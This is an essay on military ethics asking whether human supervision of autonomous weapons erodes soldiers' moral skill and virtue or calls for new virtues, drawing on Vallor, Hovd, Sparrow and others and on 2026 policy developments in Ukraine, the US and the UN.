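# Does supervising autonomous weapons erode military virtue or build new moral skills?

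## Military virtue, moral skill and the supervision of weapons

Armed forces now use machines for part of the work of finding and striking targets, and some of the soldiers who used to do that work supervise the machines instead. For example, software might pick out a truck on a village road from a drone's video feed and send a lieutenant a request to strike it, with another request following a minute later. She can approve the strike or veto it. If she does neither, the system's design determines whether the truck is struck.

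Military ethicists disagree about how years of supervising autonomous weapons affect a soldier. Some argue that she loses, or never acquires, the moral judgment that fighting well requires, because the machine does the work that would have given her practice. Others argue that supervision has its own demands, such as staying alert through long quiet shifts and overruling the machine when her superiors would rather she did not, and that a soldier can become good or bad at meeting them. Both sides use "virtue" and "skill" in narrower senses than in ordinary speech.

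### Virtue and how people acquire it

A virtue is a settled character trait that disposes a person to act well. Military virtues, such as courage, restraint and integrity, do this in war. The idea of virtue goes back to Plato and Aristotle, and Confucian and Buddhist ethics contain similar ideas. *The Future of Military Virtue* (Vallor, 2013) applies it to autonomous weapons, using honesty as its model case. Nobody is born honest. People become honest by telling the truth repeatedly, at first with guidance from someone who already has the virtue, until they see for themselves why it is good and find it easier to do. Forming character through repeated practice in this way is called habituation.

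Habituation, if it goes well, leads to practical wisdom (Aristotle's *phronesis*), the ability to see what matters morally in a particular situation and judge well what to do. An honest person with practical wisdom knows whom to tell the truth, when, how, and how much of it to tell. A soldier at a checkpoint might show practical wisdom in how he judges a car that does not slow down. The driver may be a bomber, or a father with a sick child and bad brakes. The soldier's orders set out the steps for stopping a car, but he has to judge for himself which driver he is facing.

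Aristotle also held that a good act is not necessarily a virtuous one. In a passage of the *Nicomachean Ethics* that Vallor quotes, he requires that the person have knowledge, choose the act for its own sake, and act from "a firm and unchangeable character". Suppose the truck is carrying a family and the lieutenant vetoes the strike. If she hit the wrong key, she lacked knowledge. If she vetoed because a lawyer was standing behind her, she did not choose the act for its own sake. If she would have approved the same request at the end of a long shift, her character was not firm. In every case the family lives and the log records the same correct veto. Because a record of good outcomes does not establish a supervisor's virtue, the dispute is hard to settle from strike data alone.

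Vallor distinguishes moral skill, the practical know-how of moral judgment, from virtue. Virtue requires moral skill, because a soldier who means well but lacks it will go wrong. Skill alone is not enough for virtue, since a soldier can have it and use it unreliably, or only when it benefits him. The worry about machines is first about skill, and it extends to virtue because virtue depends on skill.

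Armed forces are bound by the law of war and, for each operation, by rules of engagement that set out when soldiers may open fire. They also train character, partly because somebody has to apply the rules. Soldiers often decide to shoot in haste and on poor information, and Vallor argues that moral catastrophe becomes far more likely if no one in the chain of command has the expertise to apply the rules well.

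Vallor's other reason is that a society that expects virtue of its soldiers keeps them inside its moral community and distinct from mercenaries and criminals, though she thinks war itself cannot be virtuous. The expectation encourages restraint toward civilians and, where each side sees the other as professionals, some restraint toward the enemy. It also helps soldiers live with what they have done and civilians welcome them home. Vallor contrasts the parades for American veterans of the Second World War with the indifference and hostility that met veterans of Vietnam. This is weak evidence, since Americans were also divided over the Vietnam war, but her argument about applying rules does not depend on it.

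### Deskilling and its alternatives

"Deskilling" is a term from the study of factory work, and the standard reference is Harry Braverman's *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974). One of his examples is the machinist, who used to plan the cuts and guide the tool by hand and eye. Once factories adopted automated machine tools, planners worked out the cuts in advance, and the person at the machine loaded it and watched it run. The parts could be as good as before, or better, but the worker no longer had the chance to learn the trade and so lost much of his bargaining power.

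The concept later fell out of favour. As Vallor concedes, computers seemed to raise skills about as often as they lowered them, for instance by freeing office workers from filing and copying for more demanding tasks. She treats whether a technology deskills its users as an empirical question to be settled for each use. Moral deskilling is the loss of moral skill by a person or profession because machines or procedures take over the practices that built it. Her case that supervising weapons will have this effect rests on the claim that supervisors will no longer practise the decisions they oversee.

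Writers on the subject tend to run together four outcomes that the lieutenant's job could have.

A soldier who supervises an autonomous weapon may lose moral skill. If the software has always told her which trucks are military, she may never learn to judge for herself by looking at the truck and the road.

She may instead exchange one set of moral skills for another, which is called moral reskilling. She might become worse at judging what is happening in a village but better at recognizing when the software is unreliable, so that she trusts it as much as its reliability in the current conditions warrants (calibrated trust). People disagree about whether these new skills are moral skills or technical skills with moral consequences.

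Moral upskilling, a net gain in moral skill, is also possible. Vallor herself suggests that software could point out morally important features of the battlefield to soldiers, or give them feedback on how well their pattern of decisions fits the norms of their profession. A lieutenant using such a tool might notice a school beside the road that she would otherwise have missed.

Finally, the judgment may move to other people. An engineer chose the images from which the software learned what a military truck looks like, an analyst listed the permitted targets, and a commander set the area. This relocation can happen alongside any of the changes in the lieutenant herself. The distinction matters because the parties often measure different things. Someone who shows that engineers now exercise more moral judgment than before has shown a change in the armed forces as an institution, but not whether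 the lieutenant is losing her own judgment.

### Who decides, and when

The jobs called "supervising" a weapon differ mainly in when the human decides and what happens if the human does nothing.

A remote pilot flies an uncrewed aircraft from a ground station, watches the target through its cameras and fires the weapon. The pilot is still operating the weapon more than supervising it, but remote piloting was the first large step away from the battlefield, and most of what researchers know about fighting through a screen comes from it. Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, describe fatigue, emotional distress and cognitive overload among drone pilots, some of whom have fought in the Middle East from stations near their homes in the United States.

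With a human in the loop, the weapon cannot strike until a person approves. If the lieutenant ignores the request, the truck drives on. Larger staffs can work the same way, passing AI-generated target lists up for approval. The weak point is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output in place of one's own checking and judgment, which can leave the approver in the loop only formally.

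With a human on the loop, the weapon acts unless a supervising person stops it, so an attack goes ahead if the supervisor is inattentive. The arrangement suits defences against rockets and missiles, which may arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot. The same speed can leave little time for a veto. Vallor, drawing on a 2012 Human Rights Watch report, notes that several systems then in operation gave the operator a fraction of a second. The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" are used loosely. Vallor, for example, describes a cyber-defence supervisor who approves or rejects each counter-attack as "on the loop", although by the stricter definition that person is in the loop.

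A commander may also limit the area, duration and type of target before launch and then have no further say. Her moral judgment has to cover a class of cases in advance, so she can ask whether trucks on a certain road are likely to be military, but she won't see the particular truck the weapon attacks.

### Practice and rules in late 2026

The public evidence on how common each arrangement is comes from single cases. The most telling are from Ukraine, where both sides jam the radio links between drones and their pilots. A drone that loses its link is useless unless it can continue alone, so jamming pushes armed forces away from remote piloting and toward drones that operate within limits set before launch. Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) describes drones in Ukraine that are increasingly able to choose their own targets when Russian jamming cuts off direct control.

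In June 2026 a report surfaced that ten AI-controlled Ukrainian drones had lost their communications link, then found and attacked targets without human control, reportedly killing Russian soldiers. The claim rests on the word of a Ukrainian drone developer, Alexander Kokhanovskyy, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*. In July a Russian drone killed three civilians in the city of Zaporizhzhia. It carried cameras and an Nvidia chip but apparently no antenna, and Ukrainian air defence commanders concluded that it had guided itself for the whole flight. This is better evidence than a developer's account of his own product, though the antenna's absence from the wreckage is weaker evidence than a recovered part would be.

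The Zaporizhzhia case also shows what happens when people must make every moral judgment before launch. Moffett (2026) reports in *Faster, not wiser* that the Russians had trained the drones to attack fuel canisters, some of which stood near a petrol station. One drone went off course and exploded beside people running for shelter. Moffett calls it the first reported use of such weapons against civilians, and thinks that treating all fuel canisters as targets probably amounts to a war crime. If he is right, a person made the gravest mistake before the drone took off, and no supervisor was in a position to correct it.

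Several NATO governments are reconsidering the rule that a human must select the target. According to Semafor, British defence officials were considering in June 2026 whether to lift it, and one of them argued in the *Financial Times* that Britain's enemies would not keep to such a rule. A senior American special operations officer urged care in the same discussion, so doubts remain inside the armed forces despite the pressure for speed.

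The United States has had a directive on autonomy in weapons, number 3000.09, since November 2012. It defined an autonomous weapon as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator", according to the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group. The January 2023 version, as summarised by the U.S. Department of War (formerly the Department of Defense), requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is looser than *Wired*'s headline about the 2012 policy, which said in effect that a human would always decide when a robot kills. An approver at a screen could satisfy the requirement, and so, arguably, could a commander who sets careful limits and launches the weapon. Breaking Defense found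 that the 2023 revision added a flowchart of go/no-go decisions and a working group to oversee reviews, but no major new limits on developing such weapons.

The directive may soon change. In June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026) gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update it and ordered a review every year. It is unclear whether the department met the deadline. In July, Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, saw a more basic problem in the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means. On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would write the older phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand,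 who is behind some of the provisions, said that "lethal decisions require a conscience, not just an algorithm". NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the draft leaves open what the required judgment would look like.

In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, published a survey of ten officials, each working on a weapon or tool that uses AI. Four said their projects' requirements did not match the Pentagon's six tenets for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment (KJZZ, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, 2026). Ten officials are a small sample from more than 300 projects, and some of the projects were at an early stage. But supervisors can hardly match their trust in a machine to its reliability if nobody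 tracks how it performs in the field. Work on autonomous weapons is unlikely to slow. On 30 September Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which should take about a year to set up, according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*.

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Governments have discussed one for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement whose 128 member states decide by consensus. The chair of an expert group told a United Nations preparatory meeting that the group had adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, and the convention's review conference took up the matter in Geneva in November. According to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, around 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, while the United States,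 Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach.

The conference ended on 21 November with a compromise that gives government experts two years to draft an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (News, 2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and insisted that a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted that states had not agreed to negotiate a binding instrument at once. It wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people directly, with restrictions on the rest. Until governments agree on such rules, each decides, within the general law of war, how much a supervisor like the lieutenant has to see and do before a weapon strikes.

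## The case that supervision erodes moral skill

Vallor made the most influential case that supervising weapons erodes moral skill in her 2013 paper, and returned to it in a 2015 article that also covers other technologies. Her argument has four steps:

1. A soldier cannot have virtue without moral skill.
2. People acquire moral skill only by making moral decisions repeatedly, in real situations, and learning from the results.
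3. Autonomous weapons take over the decisions that gave soldiers this practice: whom to attack, when, and with how much force.
4. Supervising the weapon is a much narrower task and does not replace the lost practice.

If all four steps hold, an armed force that hands its targeting to machines will eventually have supervisors who are unfit to supervise them. Vallor describes this as a danger that armed forces can still avoid. She also accepts that officers can lose moral skill without any autonomous weapons, for example when their superiors push them towards legal templates and decision trees.

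### Learning by deciding

Few people dispute that virtue needs moral skill. In 2015, Vallor compared moral skill to a scaffold on which virtue may or may not take hold. Hovd (2023), in *Tools of war and virtue*, objects that Aristotle says only that a virtuous act requires knowledge, which does not show that a separate layer of skills lies beneath the virtues. He does not press the point, because Aristotle thought that people learn both virtues and crafts by habituation. A soldier without practice is worse off whether practice builds a skill first or builds the virtue directly.

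Hovd retells a story from Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* that illustrates why soldiers need more than the rules. In 2004 Scharre, then a US Army Ranger, was with a sniper team scouting Taliban infiltration routes on the border between Afghanistan and Pakistan. Villagers spotted the team, and soon a girl of five or six came towards it with a couple of goats. She was a lookout for Taliban fighters, so she was technically a lawful target under the law of war. Shooting her was unthinkable to the team, and nobody raised it as an option when they discussed the failed mission afterwards.

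Vallor holds that soldiers learn to judge well by making such decisions themselves. In the 2015 article she writes that they cannot acquire the military virtues in a classroom or even a simulator, because only war has such unstable situations and such lasting moral consequences for failure. To improve, soldiers also need to find out which of their judgments were wrong, ideally from someone who already judges well. The story of the girl does not establish that soldiers learn this in war, however, because Scharre's team may already have been unwilling to shoot a child before they went to war.

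### What a supervisor gets to practise

Supervisors may have too little time to practise moral skills, and Vallor expects the time they have to veto to shrink further. In combat between uncrewed fighter aircraft, the delay on a satellite link is already too long for a distant human to intervene. Supervisors may also have too many machines to watch. Vallor cites an American military project on swarms in which one person would oversee dozens or hundreds of drones or robots. She warns against imagining such people as wise judges, since they might have less discretion than an air traffic controller.

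The pressure on time has grown since she wrote. In a passage on American targeting with AI, *Artificial Intelligence and Data Biases* (Ringquist and Thompson, 2026) reports that the goal in 2025 was to select or dismiss targets at a rate of 1,000 decisions an hour. At that rate, one person would have 3.6 seconds per decision, and twenty people sharing the work would each have 72 seconds per decision.

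Soldiers who never handle an autonomous weapon could lose practice too. Vallor discusses an algorithm from West Point's Network Science Center that ranks targets in a terrorist network and tends to put mid-level figures above senior commanders. Its developers suggested that it might choose better than people do. If similar software also advised whether to kill or capture the target, and by what means, the officers who ran the raid might have no important moral decisions left to make. Vallor thinks they could not learn much by watching the software either, because machines reach their decisions too fast, and by too different a process, to be models of virtue for novices.

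One objection is that soldiers in combat have hardly any time to reflect either. Vallor replies that this is why they need so much practice beforehand, since expertise lets people see quickly what to do. By that reasoning, a supervisor seems worse off than a rifleman, because she has as little time and less experience. But this applies only to supervisors who are short of time. An officer who approves one strike an hour, with video of the road and a lawyer to consult, may do more careful moral thinking than a rifleman on patrol. How far supervision narrows a soldier's skills therefore depends on the posting.

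### Who is fit to overrule a machine

Vallor's most demanding claim is that supervisors are worthy of the authority to overrule a system only if they have become expert in making decisions "of the very same or a similar kind". Her example is a cyber-defence supervisor who approves or rejects each counter-attack. If the system has been making those decisions for years, nobody has had the chance to become expert in them.

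The premise becomes more convincing in light of the mistakes a supervisor has to catch. Someone who knows no Russian can spot clumsy sentences in a translation from Russian, but will miss a fluent sentence that means the opposite of the original. Similarly, the lieutenant at her screen can veto a strike on a marked ambulance without experience, but she needs experience when the software's proposal is plausible and wrong, for example because the trucks on that road before dawn usually carry vegetables to market. Someone who had spent months deciding which vehicles to stop on such roads might suspect this, and would have a better sense of how much doubt is enough to hold fire.

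If Vallor is right, the damage would also appear late. The first people to supervise a new weapon come from units that did the work themselves, so they already have judgment from that experience. Their successors are recruited directly into supervision without it, and by then the people who could have corrected their mistakes have retired. An armed force that studied only its first supervisors would find little wrong, so good early results are weaker evidence against Vallor than they might seem.

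Even so, the 2015 version of the premise is too strong, because it requires a supervisor to have more experience and practical wisdom than whatever she supervises. A supervisor who is worse than the machine on average can still be useful if she makes different mistakes. Judges can also rule on the conduct of surgeons, and defence ministers can overrule generals, without having done those jobs. But they usually have days or months to think and experts to advise them. Vallor's premise is most convincing where the supervisor must decide alone and in seconds.

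The 2013 wording does not specify how similar the earlier decisions must be. Armed forces can recruit qualified supervisors indefinitely if ten years of police work is similar enough, but they will run out if only choosing human targets in war is.

### If the machines killed fewer civilians

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that machines could one day fight more ethically than soldiers because they feel no anger, fear or wish for revenge. Vallor grants this for the sake of argument. She agrees that any moral assessment of the weapons would have to count fewer civilian deaths in their favor, but she denies that this would settle the matter.

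Vallor compares moral skill with handicraft. Many people regret the loss of craft skills to factories, even when the factory's goods are just as good, because they value the human ability to make beautiful and useful things. Vallor thinks moral skill is worth far more. The comparison does not help her much, because nobody dies when potters are kept at work, whereas on Arkin's assumption, keeping soldiers in charge for the sake of their moral skill would lead to civilian deaths, which would be hard to justify to the people at risk.

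Vallor also draws on Augustine, who thought that soldiers need compassion and benevolence in battle because war encourages cruelty and the lust for domination. Without these virtues, the moral bonds between enemies may not survive until peace returns. She points to Cambodia, Rwanda and Srebrenica, where the fighting left generations of distrust and fear. These cases show how much restraint matters in war, but they are weak evidence against machines that, on Arkin's assumption, show restraint.

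Her practical worry is more convincing. Humans would still start and oversee wars, and they would have to notice when the machines went wrong. Even if a weapon has a better record than soldiers, that record covers only the conditions in which it was measured. If the enemy changes tactics and the weapon begins to attack the wrong people, an armed force without moral skill may be slow to recognise this or to see how serious it is. So armed forces have a reason to preserve moral skill even if their only aim is to protect civilians.

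### Remedies

Vallor thinks giving up automated warfare altogether might be ideal, but she expects armed forces to find it too useful to abandon. She also expects little from training the engineers who program the weapons. They can study just war theory and the law of war, but reading does not produce moral skill, and engineers get no more practice in using force than supervisors do. War games and simulators could provide some practice, though she doubts they carry the moral gravity of real decisions.

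She would prefer to use autonomous weapons only where human judgment is consistently and gravely inadequate, and to let soldiers keep deciding everywhere else. Defence against incoming missiles might be one such case. Armed forces could also adopt the informing and feedback tools that she thinks could lead to moral upskilling.

Limiting deployment follows naturally from her premises, but it helps only supervisors who have also served where humans still decide. Armed forces would have to move people between supervisory postings and postings where humans decide, and keep enough of the latter open. Jamming in Ukraine is pushing them toward fewer such postings, because drones there take over regardless of how well the pilot was judging.

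### Whether military virtue is a separate kind

Hovd's main objection is that Vallor's argument works only if military virtue is unrelated to virtue in civilian life. If military courage is simply one form of courage, a reasonably good person who becomes a supervisor can rely mostly on the character she already has, though she must understand the new situation and learn some practical skills. Keeping her away from the battlefield would not leave her unable to tell right from wrong.

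Hovd gives two reasons to reject the idea of a separate military virtue. First, civilians could not know what such a virtue requires, so they would have no standard for judging the armed forces. The US Congress would be as unqualified to oversee its military as Vallor's unqualified supervisor is to oversee autonomous weapons, and it is hard to see what would then justify civilian control. Second, it would be unclear how soldiers become virtuous at all. The average modern soldier sees too little combat to form habits from combat alone, so military training must build on moral skills that recruits already have.

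Hovd's example is Warrant Officer Hugh Thompson, who he reports is a model of military virtue for Vallor. On 16 March 1968, American soldiers murdered between 347 and 504 unarmed people in the Vietnamese village of Son My, in the killings now known as the My Lai massacre. Thompson and his crew were supporting the operation from an observation helicopter. When he realised what was happening, he did everything he could to stop it, including landing his helicopter between fleeing civilians and the advancing troops.

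Hovd draws on Trent Angers's biography to suggest that Thompson's upbringing prepared him for this. He grew up in Georgia in a family that valued discipline and integrity and denounced racial discrimination, and he was active in the Boy Scouts and the Episcopal church. Hovd asks whether it is really impossible to imagine such a man supervising autonomous weapons well.

A defender of Vallor can reply that she does not hold the view Hovd attributes to her. In 2013 she wrote that courage and compassion look very different in battle than in civic life, which suggests that they are the same virtues in different circumstances. She also wants military virtue to keep soldiers inside society's moral community, which a wholly separate kind of virtue could not do. Her argument needs only the weaker claim that general virtues take practice to apply. An honest new doctor wants to tell a dying patient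 the truth, but she still has to learn how to do it well. Likewise, a decent recruit may want to spare civilians but be unable to pick them out in a few seconds of video.

The same reply applies to civilian control. Congress sets policy and holds officers to account, often long after the event and with testimony from people who were there. It does not decide whether to fire on a particular truck. Civilians need no experience of war to know that a massacre is wrong. But this reply implies that people without first-hand experience can judge killing well if they have time and advice, and armed forces could try to give supervisors both.

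Hovd's argument about the scarcity of combat is stronger. If soldiers could acquire military virtue only in war, as Vallor's 2015 passage says, a long peace would leave an army with hardly any virtuous soldiers, whatever weapons it used. Vallor's defenders have to give up that claim and admit that exercises, patrols and the example of good officers also help build virtue. Supervisors can have some of that training too, so the dispute is then about how much practice in real decisions they need in addition.

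The My Lai case is limited evidence for either side. Thompson's upbringing may explain why he cared enough to act, and confronting his own side took courage, but the murder of unarmed villagers is not hard to recognise as wrong. Vallor's argument is about harder judgments, such as the one about the truck, where a decent person may not understand what she is looking at. Serving in a war also did not make the killers at My Lai restrained. Practice can form bad habits as well as good ones, so habituation needs good models.

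Thompson was there to observe, which helps Hovd's argument more than Hovd notes. Thompson saw what others were doing, judged it wrong and intervened, which is close to what a supervisor of autonomous weapons has to do. However, he was near enough to land, unlike the lieutenant.

Hovd thinks technology could cause moral deskilling, but he expects it to come mainly from changes in what the military can do as an institution.

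### Deference as a habit

Commanders and their staffs increasingly work with software that recommends targets and courses of action. Ringquist and Thompson, who both teach at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff School, argue that officers who keep deferring to it may lose practical wisdom. They add to Vallor's point about missing practice that an officer who accepts recommendations without thinking also forms a habit of accepting them. This can happen even when the software improves her decisions, so better results could hide the loss of wisdom.

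They connect the temptation to take the quick answer with *akrasia*, Aristotle's term for weakness of will. The term fits an officer who knows she should look at the intelligence but approves the strike anyway because forty more are waiting, but not one who sincerely believes the software is more reliable than she is. The second officer is harder to correct because she has no sense of having done anything wrong.

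Ringquist and Thompson do not want officers to stop using AI, and they think someone who routinely ignores a tool that would improve her decisions may lack prudence. They recommend teaching staffs to plan with and without AI, partly because officers may lose access to it in war, and teaching them when to rely on their own judgment. Armed forces could do this without giving up any weapon, but practice without AI would mostly be in classrooms and exercises, where Vallor doubts that soldiers can form virtue. The argument also lacks direct evidence. Ringquist and Thompson describe how Israel used AI to speed up targeting in Gaza, but they expressly decline to say whether it deskilled the commanders.

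In *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints* (2026), Güneysu extends Vallor's argument with Herbert Kelman's 1973 account of how people come to take part in massacres their superiors have sanctioned. In Kelman's account, people stop judging an act for themselves once an authority has approved it, routine turns the killing into a series of small tasks, and the victims lose their identity as individuals. Güneysu expects all three to happen with autonomous weapons. He predicts that soldiers will obey a successful weapon as if it were a seasoned veteran, that their own work will shrink to vetting and maintenance, and that the dead will be treated as numbers.

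He thinks early signs of moral deskilling are visible among Israeli soldiers in Gaza, some of whom ridiculed the dead. He quotes the journalist Yuval Abraham's report on Lavender, a program that marked people as targets. One of Abraham's sources said human reviewers often served only as a "rubber stamp" and spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man, before authorising a bombing.

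This is evidence that the reviewers were not using moral judgment, but much weaker evidence that they had lost the ability to use it, because the army had approved the lists and did not require a thorough check. Güneysu describes harsh rules of engagement that predate the software and concedes that further research is needed to establish how much of the dehumanisation comes from AI. Lavender also recommended targets to people, so it was not an autonomous weapon.

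Güneysu's other case is American "signature strikes", in which drone crews attacked people they could not identify because their behaviour matched a pattern associated with terrorism. Crews and observers watched the video together and still hit weddings. He reasons that weapons with even less human involvement will do worse. But the crews made the decisions themselves, so the strikes also suggest that repeatedly deciding to use force does not guarantee moral skill, at least for people who decide from a distance.

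Critics have called Vallor's prediction speculative as applied to the military. Güneysu answers that researchers have documented deskilling in other occupations, such as nursing, and that soldiers are unlikely to be an exception. That evidence is a reason to look for moral deskilling in the military, though professional skill and moral skill need not decline together.

### Killing and damage to character

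Vallor wants soldiers to go on deciding when to kill because the practice can form good character. It can also cause moral injury, the harm to a person's conscience from doing, witnessing or failing to prevent something that violates their moral beliefs. In *A Taste of Armageddon*, Cappuccio, Galliott and Alnajjar (2022) regard moral injury as a deterioration of character that just societies have a duty to prevent, and ask whether armed forces are therefore obliged to replace soldiers with machines. Autonomous weapons might spare soldiers the moral injury that can come from killing, but they risk moral deskilling, which damages character through lack of practice. Cappuccio and colleagues conclude that replacement creates "problematic trade-offs" for military virtue.

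Alexander (2025), in *Conscientious Centaurs*, reads them as saying that replacing soldiers is ethically imperative. That reading is hard to reconcile with an argument that weighs one kind of damage against another. He also doubts that the machines would spare soldiers much. Alexander, a US Navy officer, points out that a Marine company commander feels responsible for what his Marines do even though he cannot control each of them once they deploy. He thinks operators may feel the same way about autonomous weapons under their command, especially if a weapon violates the law of war. He offers this as a theoretical possibility and notes that there has been little research on how such weapons affect the people who use them.

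If Alexander is right, supervisors could suffer moral injury from strikes they barely controlled, without the practice that would have taught them to judge those strikes well. Vallor thinks soldiers can acquire virtue only in the midst of war, partly because success and failure there have lifelong moral consequences. Alexander's view would weaken that reason, because a supervisor who cannot forgive herself for a strike she failed to veto also lives with such a consequence, even if she was far from where it hit.

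## The case that operators need new virtues, or old ones in new forms

Vallor starts from the practice that supervisors lose. Other ethicists, most of whom write about the pilots of armed drones, start from the new jobs and ask which virtues a person needs to do them well.

### Four virtues at a distance

In *War without virtue?* (2013), the Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow doubted that the traditional military virtues would survive the move to remote warfare. He examined courage, loyalty, honour and mercy, using the American Predator and Reaper drones as his case.

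Courage requires something to fear, and nobody in Afghanistan could shoot at a pilot in the United States. Loyalty in a combat unit means accepting danger and hardship for one's comrades, but a drone pilot may never meet the ground crew who launch the aircraft or the troops it protects. Honour depends partly on the opinion of people whose respect is worth having, including enemy soldiers and civilians near the fighting, and drone pilots meet neither group. Sparrow defines mercy as sparing someone out of compassion when one could justifiably kill him. He doubted that a camera could convey enough of a person to arouse real compassion. He also pointed out that several people often decide on a drone strike together, which leaves the pilot little discretion to spare anyone.

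A pilot can still hold her fire, but Sparrow was concerned with her character. He suggested that a pilot who watches terrified people die, with no real chance to show them mercy, may become callous over time.

Sparrow conceded that soldiers and civilians might happily give up the martial virtues for weapons that killed fewer of them. But he expected wars to still need troops on the ground, so an armed force that trains its people at consoles may lack those virtues when it needs them. He left autonomous weapons aside, and the pilots he describes still fire the missile themselves. A supervisor who only approves or vetoes strikes usually has even less contact with the people on her screen, so his worries apply to her at least as strongly.

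Jesse Kirkpatrick replied in 2015 that critics of drones had defined courage too narrowly, as a response to bodily danger, and had overlooked the dangers pilots face. Killing people seen on a screen can cause psychological injury, including post-traumatic stress disorder. Pilots may also need moral courage, the willingness to do what is right even if it could bring blame or damage their career or standing. Kirkpatrick thought they need it to take a life and to refuse an order they believe is wrong.

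Sparrow (2015), in *Martial and moral courage in tele-operated warfare*, conceded that at least some drone operators kill reluctantly and with a full sense of what they are doing, and that refusing an order can take moral courage. Two studies had by then found that some operators suffer symptoms of post-traumatic stress, at rates comparable to those of pilots in manned aircraft. Sparrow did not accept trauma as evidence of moral courage, because a killing that did not trouble a soldier at the time can haunt her later.

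Sparrow's remaining objection was that most of this courage is not martial. Medics and chaplains also risk psychological injury, and military lawyers and accountants sometimes have to refuse orders. If refusing to kill were the height of martial courage, deserters and conscientious objectors would have more of it than anyone. The only form he would call distinctively martial was the courage to kill while fully aware of what killing means. Kirkpatrick answered in *Reply to Sparrow* (2015). According to Rebera and Wood (2025), in *Virtues and Rules in War*, he insisted in effect that drone strikes are combat, so the courage they require is martial. They consider the exchange deadlocked.

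The label matters for status and medals, but much less for character. The theologian Nigel Biggar, in *An Ethic of Military Uses of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), asks why a pilot's courage should have to differ from a surgeon's or an armed police officer's. If it does not, a recruit can bring it from civilian life, much as Hovd argues. A more serious problem is that the job may rarely call for courage. Sparrow pointed out in 2013 that the drone's data links leave a record, which makes commanders wary of giving unlawful orders and reassures a pilot who refuses one. The record protects civilians, but it also gives pilots fewer chances to practise refusing such orders.

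### Virtues or rules

If the traditional virtues fit operators badly, armed forces could draw up a new list centred on restraint, according to the military ethicist Peter Olsthoorn in *Ethics for Drone Operators* (2021). He suggests looking to the four cardinal virtues of ancient ethics: courage, wisdom, temperance and justice. Of these, military lists have usually included only courage.

Armed forces could also keep the existing virtues but interpret them more broadly, so that courage includes moral courage, loyalty extends to the standards of the profession as well as to one's unit, and respect extends to foreign civilians. The US Army has described respect partly as trusting that "all people have done their jobs", and Olsthoorn takes "people" to mean colleagues. An infantry officer who puts local people first may endanger her own soldiers, but a drone pilot can put them first at no extra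 risk to herself. Olsthoorn therefore thinks operators could come closer to the impartiality of other professions.

Finally, armed forces could rely on something other than virtue, such as rules or the weighing of consequences. Marcus Schulzke and Neil Renic both argue for more emphasis on rules. In Rebera and Wood's reconstruction, Schulzke first argues that rules help an organisation by making soldiers' conduct more uniform, which helps planning, and by making it easier to judge afterwards whether someone acted properly. A soldier under fire often cannot use rules well because he has no time to interpret a complicated one. A drone pilot has more time. She can rest between missions, and she can delay a strike to check the target without endangering herself. It is therefore fair to impose more rules on her, and more demanding ones, than an infantryman could follow.

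Renic reaches a similar conclusion from history. Warriors traditionally earned the right to kill by risking their own lives. He argues that as submarines, snipers and bombers reduced that risk, armed forces came to judge soldiers more by their restraint and adherence to the laws of war.

Rebera and Wood reply that Renic describes how the warrior ethos changed but does not show that rules should now replace virtues. Against Schulzke, they argue that rules are clear only where virtue is clear too. A decent soldier can see what to do in an easy case with or without the rule, but in a hard case the soldier needs practical wisdom to interpret it. They add that a soldier has reason to suspect a rule that seems very clear where virtue is very unclear.

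That last step goes too far. Armed forces ban torture absolutely because, as Olsthoorn says, they do not want to leave the decision to individual soldiers, however virtuous. Someone who finds that rule clear but is unsure of her own judgment should follow the rule. Rules are also easier to enforce than virtues. An inspector can tell from the log whether a supervisor consulted a second source before she approved a strike, but not whether she was prudent. Rebera and Wood have a stronger case where a machine makes an unfamiliar mistake, since nobody can write a specific rule for an error nobody has foreseen.

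Schulzke and his critics both assume that distance gives operators time. Rebera and Wood agree with him that operators out of danger can deliberate better than soldiers in battle, and so have fewer excuses for mistakes. They think this is the only moral disruption that drones or autonomous weapons cause. Their conclusion fits a Reaper pilot who watches a house for weeks, but not a supervisor who shares 1,000 targeting decisions an hour with a small staff or has a second to stop an interceptor, because she is as rushed as a rifleman even though she is as safe as the pilot.

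### A surrender in Ukraine

Rebera and Wood think Sparrow exaggerates the threat to the traditional virtues. New weapons have provoked similar alarm before. In 1139 the Second Lateran Council, a gathering of the Catholic Church, banned the "murderous art" of crossbowmen and archers, but soldiers continued to show courage and mercy long after the crossbow had spread.

They argue that training in courage has always been partly training in moral courage because, as the psychologist and wartime lieutenant Norman Dixon noted, soldiers often fear disgrace more than death. They add that armies teach loyalty to the regiment and the state as well as to the person in the next trench, and that killing enemies who cannot shoot back is not inherently dishonourable, because soldiers may lawfully fire on a fleeing enemy who could regroup and return.

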